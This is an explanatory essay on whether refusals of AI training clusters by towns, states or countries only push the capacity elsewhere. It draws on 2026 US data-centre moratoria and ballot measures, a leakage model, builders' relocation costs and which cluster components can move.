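# Whether a local or national veto over AI training clusters would only move them elsewhere

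## What a host's veto covers

Under site-based consent, the people who live where a facility would stand, or their government, may refuse it. Here the facility is an AI training cluster, a large set of AI chips linked to train one model together. During 2026 many American towns, and the state of New York, used such powers against large data centres. Their refusals raise the question of whether the refused computing capacity ("compute" for short) goes unbuilt or is built somewhere else. The answer may hardly matter to the host, meaning the community, state or country on whose land the cluster would stand, but it matters a great deal to anyone who worries about the model the cluster would train.

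### The legal forms of refusal

The simplest form of veto is a zoning refusal. A builder, the firm that constructs or operates a data centre, often needs the local government to reclassify farmland as industrial land, and the government can decline. Residents can also decide by public vote, and Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a running list from an American elections encyclopaedia, shows several ways this can happen. A council may refer a question to voters, as Monterey Park in California did. Residents may gather signatures for a referendum against a decision the council has already made, such as a rezoning in Augusta, Michigan. Or they may propose a new rule through a ballot initiative. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters backed an initiative that requires the city to ask them before it creates a large tax-incentive district.

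State law determines how much of this a town may do. A Missouri judge ruled in March 2026 that residents of Independence could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. Georgia's constitution allows a county referendum if 10% of registered voters sign a petition. In Coweta County that meant 10,971 signatures, and the organisers met the requirement with 11,065 (CBS News, *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, 2026). On 12 January 2027 the county is due to vote on repealing the rezoning for a campus called Project Sail and on banning all data centres in the county. The project is valued at $17 billion (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail'*, 2026).

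Higher authorities can block projects in other ways. A state can declare a moratorium, a temporary halt to permits or construction. A grid operator can refuse to connect a site. Ireland's did so around Dublin from 2021 until December 2025, according to a list of restrictions published by CNA (2026), and new sites there must now provide their own generators. A grid operator's refusal may not count as a veto, since it is based on engineering limits and nobody votes on it, but it stops a project just as surely. National governments can also control permits directly. The Dutch government has confined very large data centres to two locations since 2022, though Microsoft won approval in January 2026 for a project that it had split into three towers, each below the size limit.

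### Training a model and running it

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need, and much of the work inside has nothing to do with AI. Cloud computing, the storage and software that customers rent over the internet, still makes up most of the load, as WVXU reported in *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026), although AI is the main reason for new construction.

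An AI model is a very long list of numbers. To train one, an AI company starts with numbers that are close to random, feeds in text or images, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Thousands of chips share the work and have to exchange results continually, so the company wants them tightly linked. The run ends after some weeks or months and produces a file containing the final numbers.

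Running the model for users, which engineers call inference, is separate from training. The company copies the model file to other machines, which answer requests. A single request needs only a small group of chips, and the machines can be in many cities or countries at once. A finished model therefore doesn't have to run where the company trained it, and the town that hosted the training may never host a copy.

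### Local burden and model risk

People have two reasons to refuse a training cluster. One is the local burden of higher electricity bills, water use, noise, and air pollution from generators. The other is model risk, the harm that people could do with the trained model or that the model could cause by acting in ways its makers did not intend. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, being far from the cluster does not protect the hospital.

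A host's veto is well suited to local burdens, because blocking a cluster also keeps out its generators and cooling fans. Electricity bills are a partial exception, since households across a region share a grid and a cluster in the next county may still raise what they pay. Even so, the people who hold the veto are roughly the people who bear most of the burden.

Model risk, unlike noise or water use, is not confined to the host. A town that refuses a cluster is still exposed to the model if the company trains it elsewhere, while a town that agrees accepts the risk for everyone else without giving them a vote. Suppose a town turns down a 100-megawatt cluster and builders respond by putting up 90 megawatts in other places. The share that reappears, 90% in this invented case, is the leakage rate. The town avoids the noise and water use of all 100 megawatts, but the world's capacity is only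 10 megawatts lower than it would have been. In general, refusing capacity C at leakage rate L removes C from the host and (1 − L) × C from the world, so when leakage is complete, the veto still spares the town the noise and water use but removes no compute from the world.

Even (1 − L) × C probably overstates how much the veto protects against model risk, since a company with somewhat fewer chips may train the same model a few months later. The veto still affects the risk by delaying training, raising its cost, and letting the host obtain concessions in return for agreeing. The effect would be much larger if every feasible host refused, meaning every host that can supply the power, land, network links and legal access to chips that a cluster needs.

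The idea of consent-based siting comes from radioactive waste, where a refusal is harder to get around because there are far fewer possible sites than for training clusters. A deep repository needs rock that will stay stable and keep water away from the waste for many thousands of years. Spent fuel travels in heavy shielded casks, along routes whose residents may object too, and many countries restrict imports of other countries' waste. In the United States, Congress narrowed the search in 1987 to a single site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada fought the plan, and decades later most of the fuel is still at the power stations that produced it.

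### Who has refused so far

New York was the first state to act, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. The order suspends discretionary permits from the state's environmental department for any data centre capable of drawing 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) calls this a ban, which is too strong, because the order covers only these permits and lasts only until another department finishes an environmental review. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the order contains no deadline.

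The order exempts applications that the department had declared complete before 14 July. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that local permits continue as before. The state legislature had passed a broader bill on 4 June that would halt siting, construction and the start of operations for one year, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Hochul's staff said in July that they needed more time to review it.

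Maine's legislature had earlier passed a moratorium on data centres above 20 megawatts, to run until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. She supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill had it exempted a development at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research centre in New York. In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, a step DCD called a de facto moratorium in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. By June, legislators in 14 states had proposed some form of moratorium, by the Rockefeller Institute's count. The size thresholds ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin.

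Most refusals are local. By August, the news site Heatmap had counted more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres, according to Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, became the first American city to ban them by popular vote. Its measure passed on 2 June by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026), and stopped at least one project that was almost ready to build.

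In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Ballotpedia's tally, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) adds six measures decided earlier in the year, all in favour of limits, which brings the total to 46 out of 47. Another tracker, Redbud Consulting, found at least 45 measures on 3 November alone. The reason for the difference is not obvious, but it does not change the overall pattern.

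What the 40 results did is less uniform than the headlines suggested. Regrouped by their effect, the measures in Bonatesta's breakdown look like this:

| Result on 3 November 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 |
| Partial ban (large sites only, or with narrow exceptions) | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Voters rejected a particular site or a developer's terms | 6 |
| New zoning, voter-approval or financial-guarantee rules | 5 |
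| Non-binding vote against data centres | 9 |
| Voters rejected a stricter review process | 1 |

Of the 41 measures, 20 closed a jurisdiction to some or all data centres, three of those for only six months, and nine had no legal force. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) had a headline saying that all ten states had voted for bans, but full bans passed only in California, Florida and Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio where Ballotpedia lists three, perhaps because Ballotpedia classes a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

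The one exception, Harwood in North Dakota, was not a clear endorsement either. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large projects. Greenwood (2026) points out in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the rule would not have applied to the multibillion-dollar data centre that Applied Digital was already building there. A councilman still feared, he told The Straits Times (*US midterms*, 2026), that the company might have responded to the rule by seeking to detach its land from the city, and that Harwood would then have lost the tax revenue. Detachment would also have removed the data centre from the city's authority without the company having to move it.

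The industry then had a clearer success on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas. About 65% of some 1,000 voters approved two ordinances that allow up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion project, as the Arkansas Advocate reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Adding those two votes to Ballotpedia's figures makes 46 out of 49 for limits. But the Clarksville ballot was about financing, and construction had begun months before.

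### What the refusals were about

Nearly all of this concerns local burden. New York's review has to cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports that in the same announcement Hochul gave the regulation of advanced AI to a new, separate office, where developers will report serious safety incidents. The exemptions also suggest that the state does not mean to withhold consent from AI itself. Research facilities may go ahead, and MeriTalk lists among them Empire AI, a consortium that gives researchers computing power for AI.

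New York and Perry, Ohio, have said on what terms they would agree, and none of those terms concerns what a company would train in the building. New York wants developers to pay for grid improvements and contribute to community funds. Perry wants financial guarantees behind promises of jobs and tax revenue.

Voters' own accounts are similar. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land, noise and the grid. An organiser in northern Florida told Capital B that utility bills and data centres come up almost every time he knocks on a door (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Keith Durkin, who directs a civics institute at Ohio Northern University, cited electric bills, the grid and local control over zoning in an interview with Fox 2 Detroit (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

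Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres is partly about AI itself. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. An industry lobbyist conceded to WVXU that some of the opposition may come from concern about AI, and Vermont's proposed moratorium applies specifically to AI data centres. But the exit poll combined two subjects in one question, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about AI models. The local rules don't separate the two either. Many of the new limits start at 25 megawatts. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote of a proposed statewide cap in Ohio that many planned sites for AI training or inference would exceed that level. Such a cap covers a training cluster because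 of its size, so it also covers a cloud-storage site of the same size and would allow a smaller cluster, whatever the company trained there.

These votes are good evidence of where Americans will tolerate data centres, but not yet of whether anyone has accepted or refused the risks of a model. Some of the people behind the votes would not count relocation as a failure. Kristin Wade, who gathered signatures in Coweta County, told CBS News that she considers data centres necessary for the country's future but objects to this one because the county had rezoned rural conservation land for it. She would like it to go on land that is already industrial.

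## How a refusal becomes a relocation

If Coweta County votes in January to repeal the rezoning for Project Sail, the campus may be built on industrial land nearby, as Wade would like, in another state, or not at all. Which of these happens depends on the builder, who will mostly be comparing costs.

### The builder's choice

A refused builder can accept the host's terms, wait for the rules to change, sue, or look for another site. It can also do several of these at once, such as suing in one county while negotiating for land in another. Sometimes it can keep the site and avoid the rule, as Microsoft did in the Netherlands by splitting its project into three towers.

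Waiting costs little in cash, but the builder loses the income from the idle months, and in New York it can't know how many there will be. A lawsuit adds legal fees to the delay and may fail. Moving costs whatever the second site requires beyond the first, such as dearer land, a new grid connection and a fresh round of permits, and it usually takes time as well. Let T be the cost of the host's terms, M the extra cost of the new site, D the months of extra delay and v the value of one month to the builder. If the choice is between paying and moving, the builder moves when

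M + vD < T.

Suppose a county asks for $200 million in grid improvements and community payments. A site elsewhere would cost $60 million more to develop and would open six months later, and each month of delay costs the builder $20 million. Moving then costs 60 + 6 × 20 = $180 million, so the builder leaves. If the other site would open eight months later instead, moving costs $220 million, so the builder stays and pays. The county's demands are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on how quickly the builder could open elsewhere, which the county doesn't control and may not know.

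A flat ban offers the builder no terms on which to stay, so T drops out of the comparison. The builder moves if the project is worth more than the cost of moving it, and otherwise gives up. A ban can therefore drive out a project that would have stayed and paid to meet terms, but it can also end one that was barely profitable.

Other hosts can lower M by offering incentives. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, observe that most bargaining over the entry of foreign firms now happens locally, with cities competing for investment in "locational tournaments". Clarksville's vote for bond financing suggests some towns are willing to compete for data centres too. If the incentives are generous enough, M is negative, and a refused builder may end up better off.

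### How many hosts have to refuse

To relocate one cluster, a builder needs only one other host to agree. Suppose there are N feasible hosts, each of which agrees with probability p, independently of the others. A single host refuses with probability 1 − p, and all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one agrees is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 41 hosts, the number of local measures in the November midterms, each had only an independent 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 0.95^41, or about 12%. The builder would have about an 88% chance of finding a site, even though each host would be very likely to turn it down.

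This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that hosts decide independently. Neighbouring towns follow the same news and often share a utility, and a state moratorium would bind all of them. Suppose instead that in half of cases every host refuses, and in the other half each host agrees independently with probability 10%. The average p is still 5% and the average number of willing hosts is still about two, but the chance that at least one agrees is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^41), or about 49%. The willing hosts are all concentrated in one half of cases, where the builder needs only one of them, and in the other half it won't find any however long it searches.

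| Feasible hosts | Chance of at least one agreement, independent decisions | Chance of at least one agreement, linked decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 41 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

If a builder has five possible hosts, the link between their decisions hardly affects its chances of finding a site, but with a hundred hosts it halves those chances. Someone who wants refusals to reduce the world's compute should therefore focus less on persuading one more town than on getting many towns to refuse together, for example through a state law.

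These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The places that voted in November were mostly places where opponents had already organised, and the United States has more than 3,000 counties, though many of them could not power a large cluster. The value of p can also change. As refusals accumulate, builders have reason to offer the remaining hosts more, and some of those hosts will change their minds. However, a willing host may have room for only one cluster, so two refused builders may need two hosts. If hosts decide independently and p is 5%, the chance that at least two of 41 agree is 61%.

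Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive the same formula for a related problem. Their agents all want to serve the common good, but each makes a random error in judging whether some action would do so. If the action is harmful, anyone who takes it has overestimated its value, and the chance that someone will take it rises with the number of agents who could. In one example, the true value of the action is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Four agents are enough to bring the chance of a mistaken action to about 50%. They also imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols, where nineteen decide against it and the twentieth goes ahead.

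Unlike these agents, a county that accepts a cluster need not have misjudged anything. It may be right that the tax revenue outweighs the noise for its residents, while most of the risk from the model falls on people elsewhere. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information as a first defence, which could correct a mistake but would not resolve a conflict of interest. Their warning about national law applies more directly here. If everyone defers to their own country's law, the country that views the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it, so the problem reappears between countries.

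A veto lets any one member of a group block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. Calling site-based consent a "veto" suggests that each host has this power. A host can block the use of its own site, but it can't block the training run, because the company needs only one host to agree and can go ahead even if every other host refuses.

### Measuring leakage

The leakage rate covers only the capacity that builders put up elsewhere because of a refusal. It is hard to measure because they would have built much of the capacity in other places anyway.

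Suppose hosts refuse 2 gigawatts of clusters in one year. Three years later, builders have added 5 gigawatts elsewhere, compared with the 3.8 they would have added without the refusals. The refusals caused the extra 1.2 gigawatts, so the leakage rate is 1.2 / 2 = 60%, and the world has 0.8 gigawatts less than it would have had. Someone who saw only the 2 gigawatts refused and the 5 built could easily conclude that everything had moved. The leakage estimate depends most on the 3.8 figure, which nobody can observe directly.

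Tracking only the refused builder can also miss a relocation, because the builder may abandon the project while the AI company that wanted the chips rents them from a competitor. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on the firms that supply computing capacity, that AI companies often rent large clusters because of the upfront cost of building them. The big suppliers already have data centres in many countries, and customers can use them remotely. A refusal in one town can therefore lead a different company to build on another continent, with no visible connection between the two.

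Delayed capacity should be counted separately from capacity that is never built. If the 1.2 gigawatts open nine months later than they would have at the refused sites, the world loses 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 gigawatt-years of computing, once. The 0.8 gigawatts that nobody builds are a loss of 0.8 gigawatt-years every year. An analyst who measured leakage six months after the refusals might find none, even though most of the capacity was on its way. The delay may be valuable to someone who wants more time for safety research or legislation, but much less so to someone who thinks nobody should train the model at all.

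The leakage rate can also be above 100% or below zero. A builder that finds a larger site with cheaper power may build more than it first planned, which puts the rate above 100%. The rate is negative if a refusal persuades neighbouring hosts to refuse as well and the world loses more capacity than the first host turned away.

### Bargaining before and after construction

A host may also want to change the terms once the cluster is running. Raymond Vernon, who led a long Harvard study of multinational companies, argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that bargaining power shifts from the company to the host once the company has built its facility. He called this the obsolescing bargain.

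In Eden and colleagues' account, a company can choose among several countries before it invests, so a government that wants the investment has to offer good terms. The company then spends heavily on something it can't take away, such as a mine. If the mine proves more profitable than anyone expected and the profits go abroad, the government comes to think it got a poor deal. By then local firms may also have learned to do the work. The government raises taxes, adds conditions or, at the extreme, seizes the mine. In 1971 Chile nationalised the copper operations of two American companies. Anaconda, which had no allies in the country, received no compensation, while Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment.

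The theory did less well outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that bargaining power did explain relations between companies and governments, but that the original bargain had no built-in tendency to decay in manufacturing. Eden and colleagues explain that factories tend to be smaller and more mobile than mines, that their technology is harder to copy, and that continued new investment keeps the host dependent on the company. In Mexico's car industry, contrary to the theory, the government was strongest at the start, when foreign carmakers wanted access to Mexican buyers, and the carmakers gained power as they became part of the local economy.

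A training cluster's building, substation and grid connection are fixed in place, like a mine, but its chips, the costliest part, can be trucked elsewhere, like factory equipment. Oil companies also had movable equipment when they fought Canada over its National Energy Program. According to an account cited by Eden and colleagues, they moved their drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments, enlisted the American government and eventually defeated the programme. Canada still had the oil, but it needed the rigs to extract it.

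A company's threat to unplug its chips carries little weight unless it has a spare building with power, because chips without power earn nothing. The relocation condition still applies after construction, but the threshold is now the cost of moving the chips plus the value of the time they spend idle, and the host can raise its demands up to that amount. Since AI companies replace their chips every few years, a company may not need to move its existing chips at all, because it can install the next generation somewhere else.

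Eden (2000) writes in *The realist adjusts the sails* that Vernon's last book described how governments compete for a plant and then, once they have it, ask the company, "What have you done for me lately?" A government that hosts a cluster would be unwise to count on winning more after the cluster is built. It does better to secure money before construction, as Perry, Ohio, wants to do with its financial guarantees, because it keeps the deposit when the company removes the chips.

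The host's later bargaining power is even less useful against model risk. Seizing the whole building would not give the host control over copies of the finished model in other countries. At most, the host could influence the training of the next model.

### The dispute over competing jurisdictions

People have long disputed whether it is bad for governments to compete for investment in this way. Charles Tiebout, an American economist, made the classic case for competition in the 1950s. He argued that if people can move freely among many towns with different taxes and services, they will settle in the ones that suit them, and towns will have reason to provide what residents want. In the 1990s Richard Revesz, a law professor, used similar reasoning to defend competition among American states over environmental standards. In his account, a state that relaxes its standards gains jobs and tax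 revenue but also gets dirtier air, so it has no reason to relax them so far that its residents lose more than they gain. He added that a national minimum standard would not end the competition, because states could still undercut one another on taxes or other rules.

Daniel Esty, another law professor, was much less confident in the states. He argued that pollution crosses borders, that small governments often lack the scientific staff to judge what they are accepting, and that an industry with a lot at stake usually organises better than the residents who would breathe the fumes. States may also lower their standards because they expect rival states to do the same.

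Revesz's side has a fairly good case on data centres' noise, water and land use. If one town values quiet more than revenue and another has an empty industrial estate, moving the cluster from the first to the second may leave both better off. Esty's doubts still apply to how well a small council can judge a builder's promises, but better advice and financial guarantees would partly address them.

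The argument doesn't hold for the risks from AI models, because Tiebout assumed that one town's choices don't affect others. Revesz himself accepted harm across borders as a good reason for central regulation. Since most of the risk falls outside the county hosting a cluster, even a well-informed county with a perfectly representative council will approve one more readily than everyone else would want.

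### Regulatory flight and the reply

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raises the same worry about rules for AI companies. The paper proposes safety standards for the most capable models and lists "regulatory flight" among the problems that need further work, since strict rules could be counterproductive if companies responded by moving their activities to places with looser ones. It suggests applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction may use, on the grounds that people are unlikely to move in order to use a different model and companies will want to keep them as customers. It gives no evidence of how often regulatory flight happens.

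Heim and colleagues warn that if one country alone imposes oversight on compute suppliers, the suppliers and their customers may move to countries with less of it. The first country could then lose both business and its ability to see what companies are training. Some governments might advertise their light regulation, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. The comparison is suggestive but rather loose, because relocating a training cluster can require several hundred megawatts of electricity at the new site, while moving a company's legal home for tax purposes does not.

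Heim and colleagues also expect that oversight by a single country would push malicious actors and high-risk projects towards places with less scrutiny. If they are right, a low leakage rate could be misleading. Suppose only 10% of the refused capacity moves, but that 10% includes the training run that most needed supervision. The policy would look successful when measured in gigawatts, but the greatest danger would be unchanged or worse. This concern applies more to oversight of what companies train than to the refusals of 2026, which didn't distinguish between risky and harmless models.

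Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that industry overstates the problem. He treats warnings about departing talent and capital as part of a "low drag" assumption, the belief that safety rules slow AI development so much that a country must give them up to compete. OpenAI, for example, told the British government during a consultation on copyright that companies decide where to train models according to regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. OpenAI makes such decisions, so its testimony is useful, but it was arguing for rules that would suit it. A survey that Abiri cites found that 43% of British technology founders were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Considering a move doesn't commit a founder to making one, and a headquarters is much easier to move than a cluster.

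Against this, Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less to its digital regulation. He also points to a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision and cut the average wait for authorisation by 40%. He thinks clear rules can even attract investment. He grants that bad rules hold firms back, as American banking regulation did after the financial crisis, when it raised costs most for small banks.

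Most of this evidence concerns innovation and the cost of compliance, so it bears on location only indirectly. In terms of the relocation condition, Abiri's claim is that T is usually small for a well-designed safety rule, and a company will not abandon a good site to avoid a small cost. That seems right for reporting duties or safety tests, and it may hold for a host that asks for modest payments towards the grid. It gives no reason to expect builders to stay under a flat ban, since they can't comply with one at any price and can only fight, wait, leave or give up.

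## Which parts of a training cluster can move

A builder that gives up on a site can usually keep the computing hardware, which is the most expensive part of the cluster. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size and cost of these sites from satellite images and permits, puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). About $30 billion of that (68%) buys computing hardware, and the other $14 billion buys everything else, from the cooling plant to the land. Bank of America's analysts put the hardware share at about 80%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute.

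### Cost and mobility of each part

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, by the investment research firm Bernstein, gives cost shares for some of the other equipment. The table below combines these shares with waiting times from Epoch AI, Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the Dutch bank Rabobank, and *US Grid Constraints* by Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis.

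| Part | Share of capital cost | Time to obtain | Can it move before construction? | Can it move afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and the network between them | 70–80% | Depends on the maker's order book; usually arrives last | Yes | Yes, after months of idle time |
| Turbines and generators | About 6% | 3–4 years for large gas turbines, less for engines and fuel cells | Yes | Often |
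| Transformers and battery backup | About 9% | 2–5 years for large transformers | If the new site suits them | With difficulty |
| Cooling | About 4% | Fitted during construction | Yes | In part |
| Buildings and land | Most of the remainder | 1–3.6 years from first construction to 1 gigawatt | Only the plans | No |
| Grid connection | Mostly substations and lines | 3–7 years in the United States | No | No |
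| Outside fibre links | Small | Depends on distance | Only the plans | No |
| Staff and security | Mainly running costs | Arranged during construction | Yes | In part |

Chips cost much the same everywhere and tend to arrive at the end of construction. If a host refuses a cluster during planning, the owner of the chips can send them to another site, provided the owner has any export licence required. The new site must have enough power and cooling for them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that the servers in a current cluster pack 72 AI chips into a single rack, so an ordinary office data centre may be unsuitable.

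Moving the chips after installation costs much more. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site puts the annual cost of servers, including the cost of capital, at about 24% of their purchase price. On $30 billion of hardware that comes to $7.2 billion a year, whether the chips run or not. In its study of building times, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If a company needed that long to reinstall its chips in a finished building with power, and none of them ran in the meantime, the delay would cost about $3 billion. The loss would be larger if the cluster were profitable and smaller if the company moved the racks in stages. This is a rough estimate of the host's bargaining power after construction, which lasts until the chips need replacing after three to six years.

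The parts that are slow to obtain cost comparatively little. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so one that suits the first site may not suit the second. A place in the queue for a grid connection is valid only for a particular location. The company can recruit permanent staff while it builds, and specialist construction crews can travel to the next project.

Epoch AI's model has no separate line for security, which can become a large cost in a war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that insurers would charge 1% of capital cost a year during a prolonged conflict in the Gulf, or $440 million a year on a $44 billion cluster.

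### Time to power

Most of the cost of moving thus comes from the wait for a second site with electricity. The industry calls this wait "time to power". Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries to compare it with other costs. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its life, they estimate the following losses:

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
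|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |

Electricity matters less than the public debate suggests because the chips cost so much. Epoch AI's annual cost model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and chips that use 71% of their capacity on average. Including cooling, electricity for a gigawatt costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the $8.5 billion total.

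In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month once full. A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue, since the builder mostly postpones that income and can often put off paying for the chips too. An AI company may lose more than a landlord, because its rivals could use the time to train better models and win its customers.

These estimates give a value for v, the monthly cost of delay in the relocation condition M + vD < T. A six-month delay costs a 100-megawatt project about $59 million a month. If the next best site would open six months later and cost the same to develop, the first host could demand terms worth up to $353 million before the builder had a financial reason to leave. But if the builder already has a second site with permits and power, the delay, D, is close to zero and the host has almost no bargaining power.

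Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution that the trends in their model are more reliable than its individual figures. One important input is a price of $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip unit. If prices fell, a month of delay would cost less and electricity would matter more.

They also estimate that going from project approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, not counting any effect of the war with Iran, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Individual projects vary far more. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, switched on its first 147 megawatts after 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data centre. The country estimates start after a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of power, so they leave out the stage at which a county is most likely to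 refuse. A builder that has to start again with bare land will wait longer than these estimates.

Whether the wait reduces the world's compute depends on whether chips or powered sites are scarcer. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If TSMC's output is the limit and other powered buildings are available, the chips intended for a refused site go to another one, and leakage is close to 100%. If electricity is the limit, losing a powered site reduces the total until someone replaces it. A Wall Street analyst interviewed for the Carnegie study described a market short of electricity, in which anyone with power for a chip would find demand "whatever the power costs".

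### Generating electricity on site

A builder can shorten the wait by installing its own generators, an arrangement the industry calls "behind-the-meter" power. Vantage Data Centers did this in Virginia after the local utility said it would not be able to connect the site for many years. According to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, by the energy-data firm Cleanview, Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines and has run the site on them since September 2025. Cleanview also counted nearly 60 turbines at two sites belonging to xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

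Ontiveros and colleagues, industry analysts at a firm that sells its data to companies and investors, forecast more than 40 gigawatts of on-site power at American data centres by 2028, with well over half of new sites relying on it from that year. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year and to have none to spare beyond required reserves by 2027. They also report that utilities sometimes promise power for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029. Some AI companies have become less strict about reliability. Many of the data centres that Meta builds for itself have no backup generators and aim for 99% availability, which allows for more than 87 hours offline a year.

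The forecast requires very fast growth. Cleanview expects 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts of on-site capacity to be running at the end of 2026. It thinks another 10 gigawatts could follow in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, but it doubts that they all will. On Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*, Tim Hade of Voltus, which helps electricity users reduce their demand at busy times, called the SemiAnalysis timeline a fantasy. He expects flexible demand to matter more over the next few years, which would benefit his company. On the other side, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders. Buyers have committed money to those orders, but they still need gas, permits and sites.

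On-site gas lets a county with a pipeline host a cluster that its grid could not supply. It also makes more of the cluster movable, because a company can take the turbines to another site once the grid connection arrives. But turbines add to the noise and air pollution that residents object to. Vantage's neighbours, some of whom live a few hundred feet away, compare its turbines to jet engines. On-site gas avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it needs approvals of its own. Cleanview reports that New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant to supply a 2.45-gigawatt gas plant for one of OpenAI and Oracle's largest projects.

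### Training and serving at a distance

The distance from the chips to the users is separate from the distance between the chips. People in the industry often confuse the two by saying that training can happen anywhere while serving has to stay close to users.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a very large body of text. No user is waiting for an answer, so the cluster can be far from every user, but its chips have to combine their results after each batch of text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take 5,000 years, with each exchange of results taking about eight days.

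Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread across distant sites. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Machines in different places can generate these attempts without communicating with one another, and their copies of the model can be two to five updates old. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for its INTELLECT-2 run. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model, so roughly 80% of the computing did not need a tightly linked cluster.

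A company can easily divide the work of serving users among many sites. Distance from the user often adds little delay. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question sent 10,000 kilometres and its reply spend about a tenth of a second in the cable. Someone who waits several seconds for a written answer, or an hour for an AI agent to finish a task, will hardly notice. But the delay can disrupt a live voice conversation or the control of a robot. Some countries also require companies to keep certain data within their borders, which can force a company to serve users locally regardless of delay.

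The common claim is partly right about training and too strict about much of serving. A training site can be remote, but it needs either a lot of power in one place or excellent links to other sites. Serving can be spread across many smaller sites, and much of it can be abroad.

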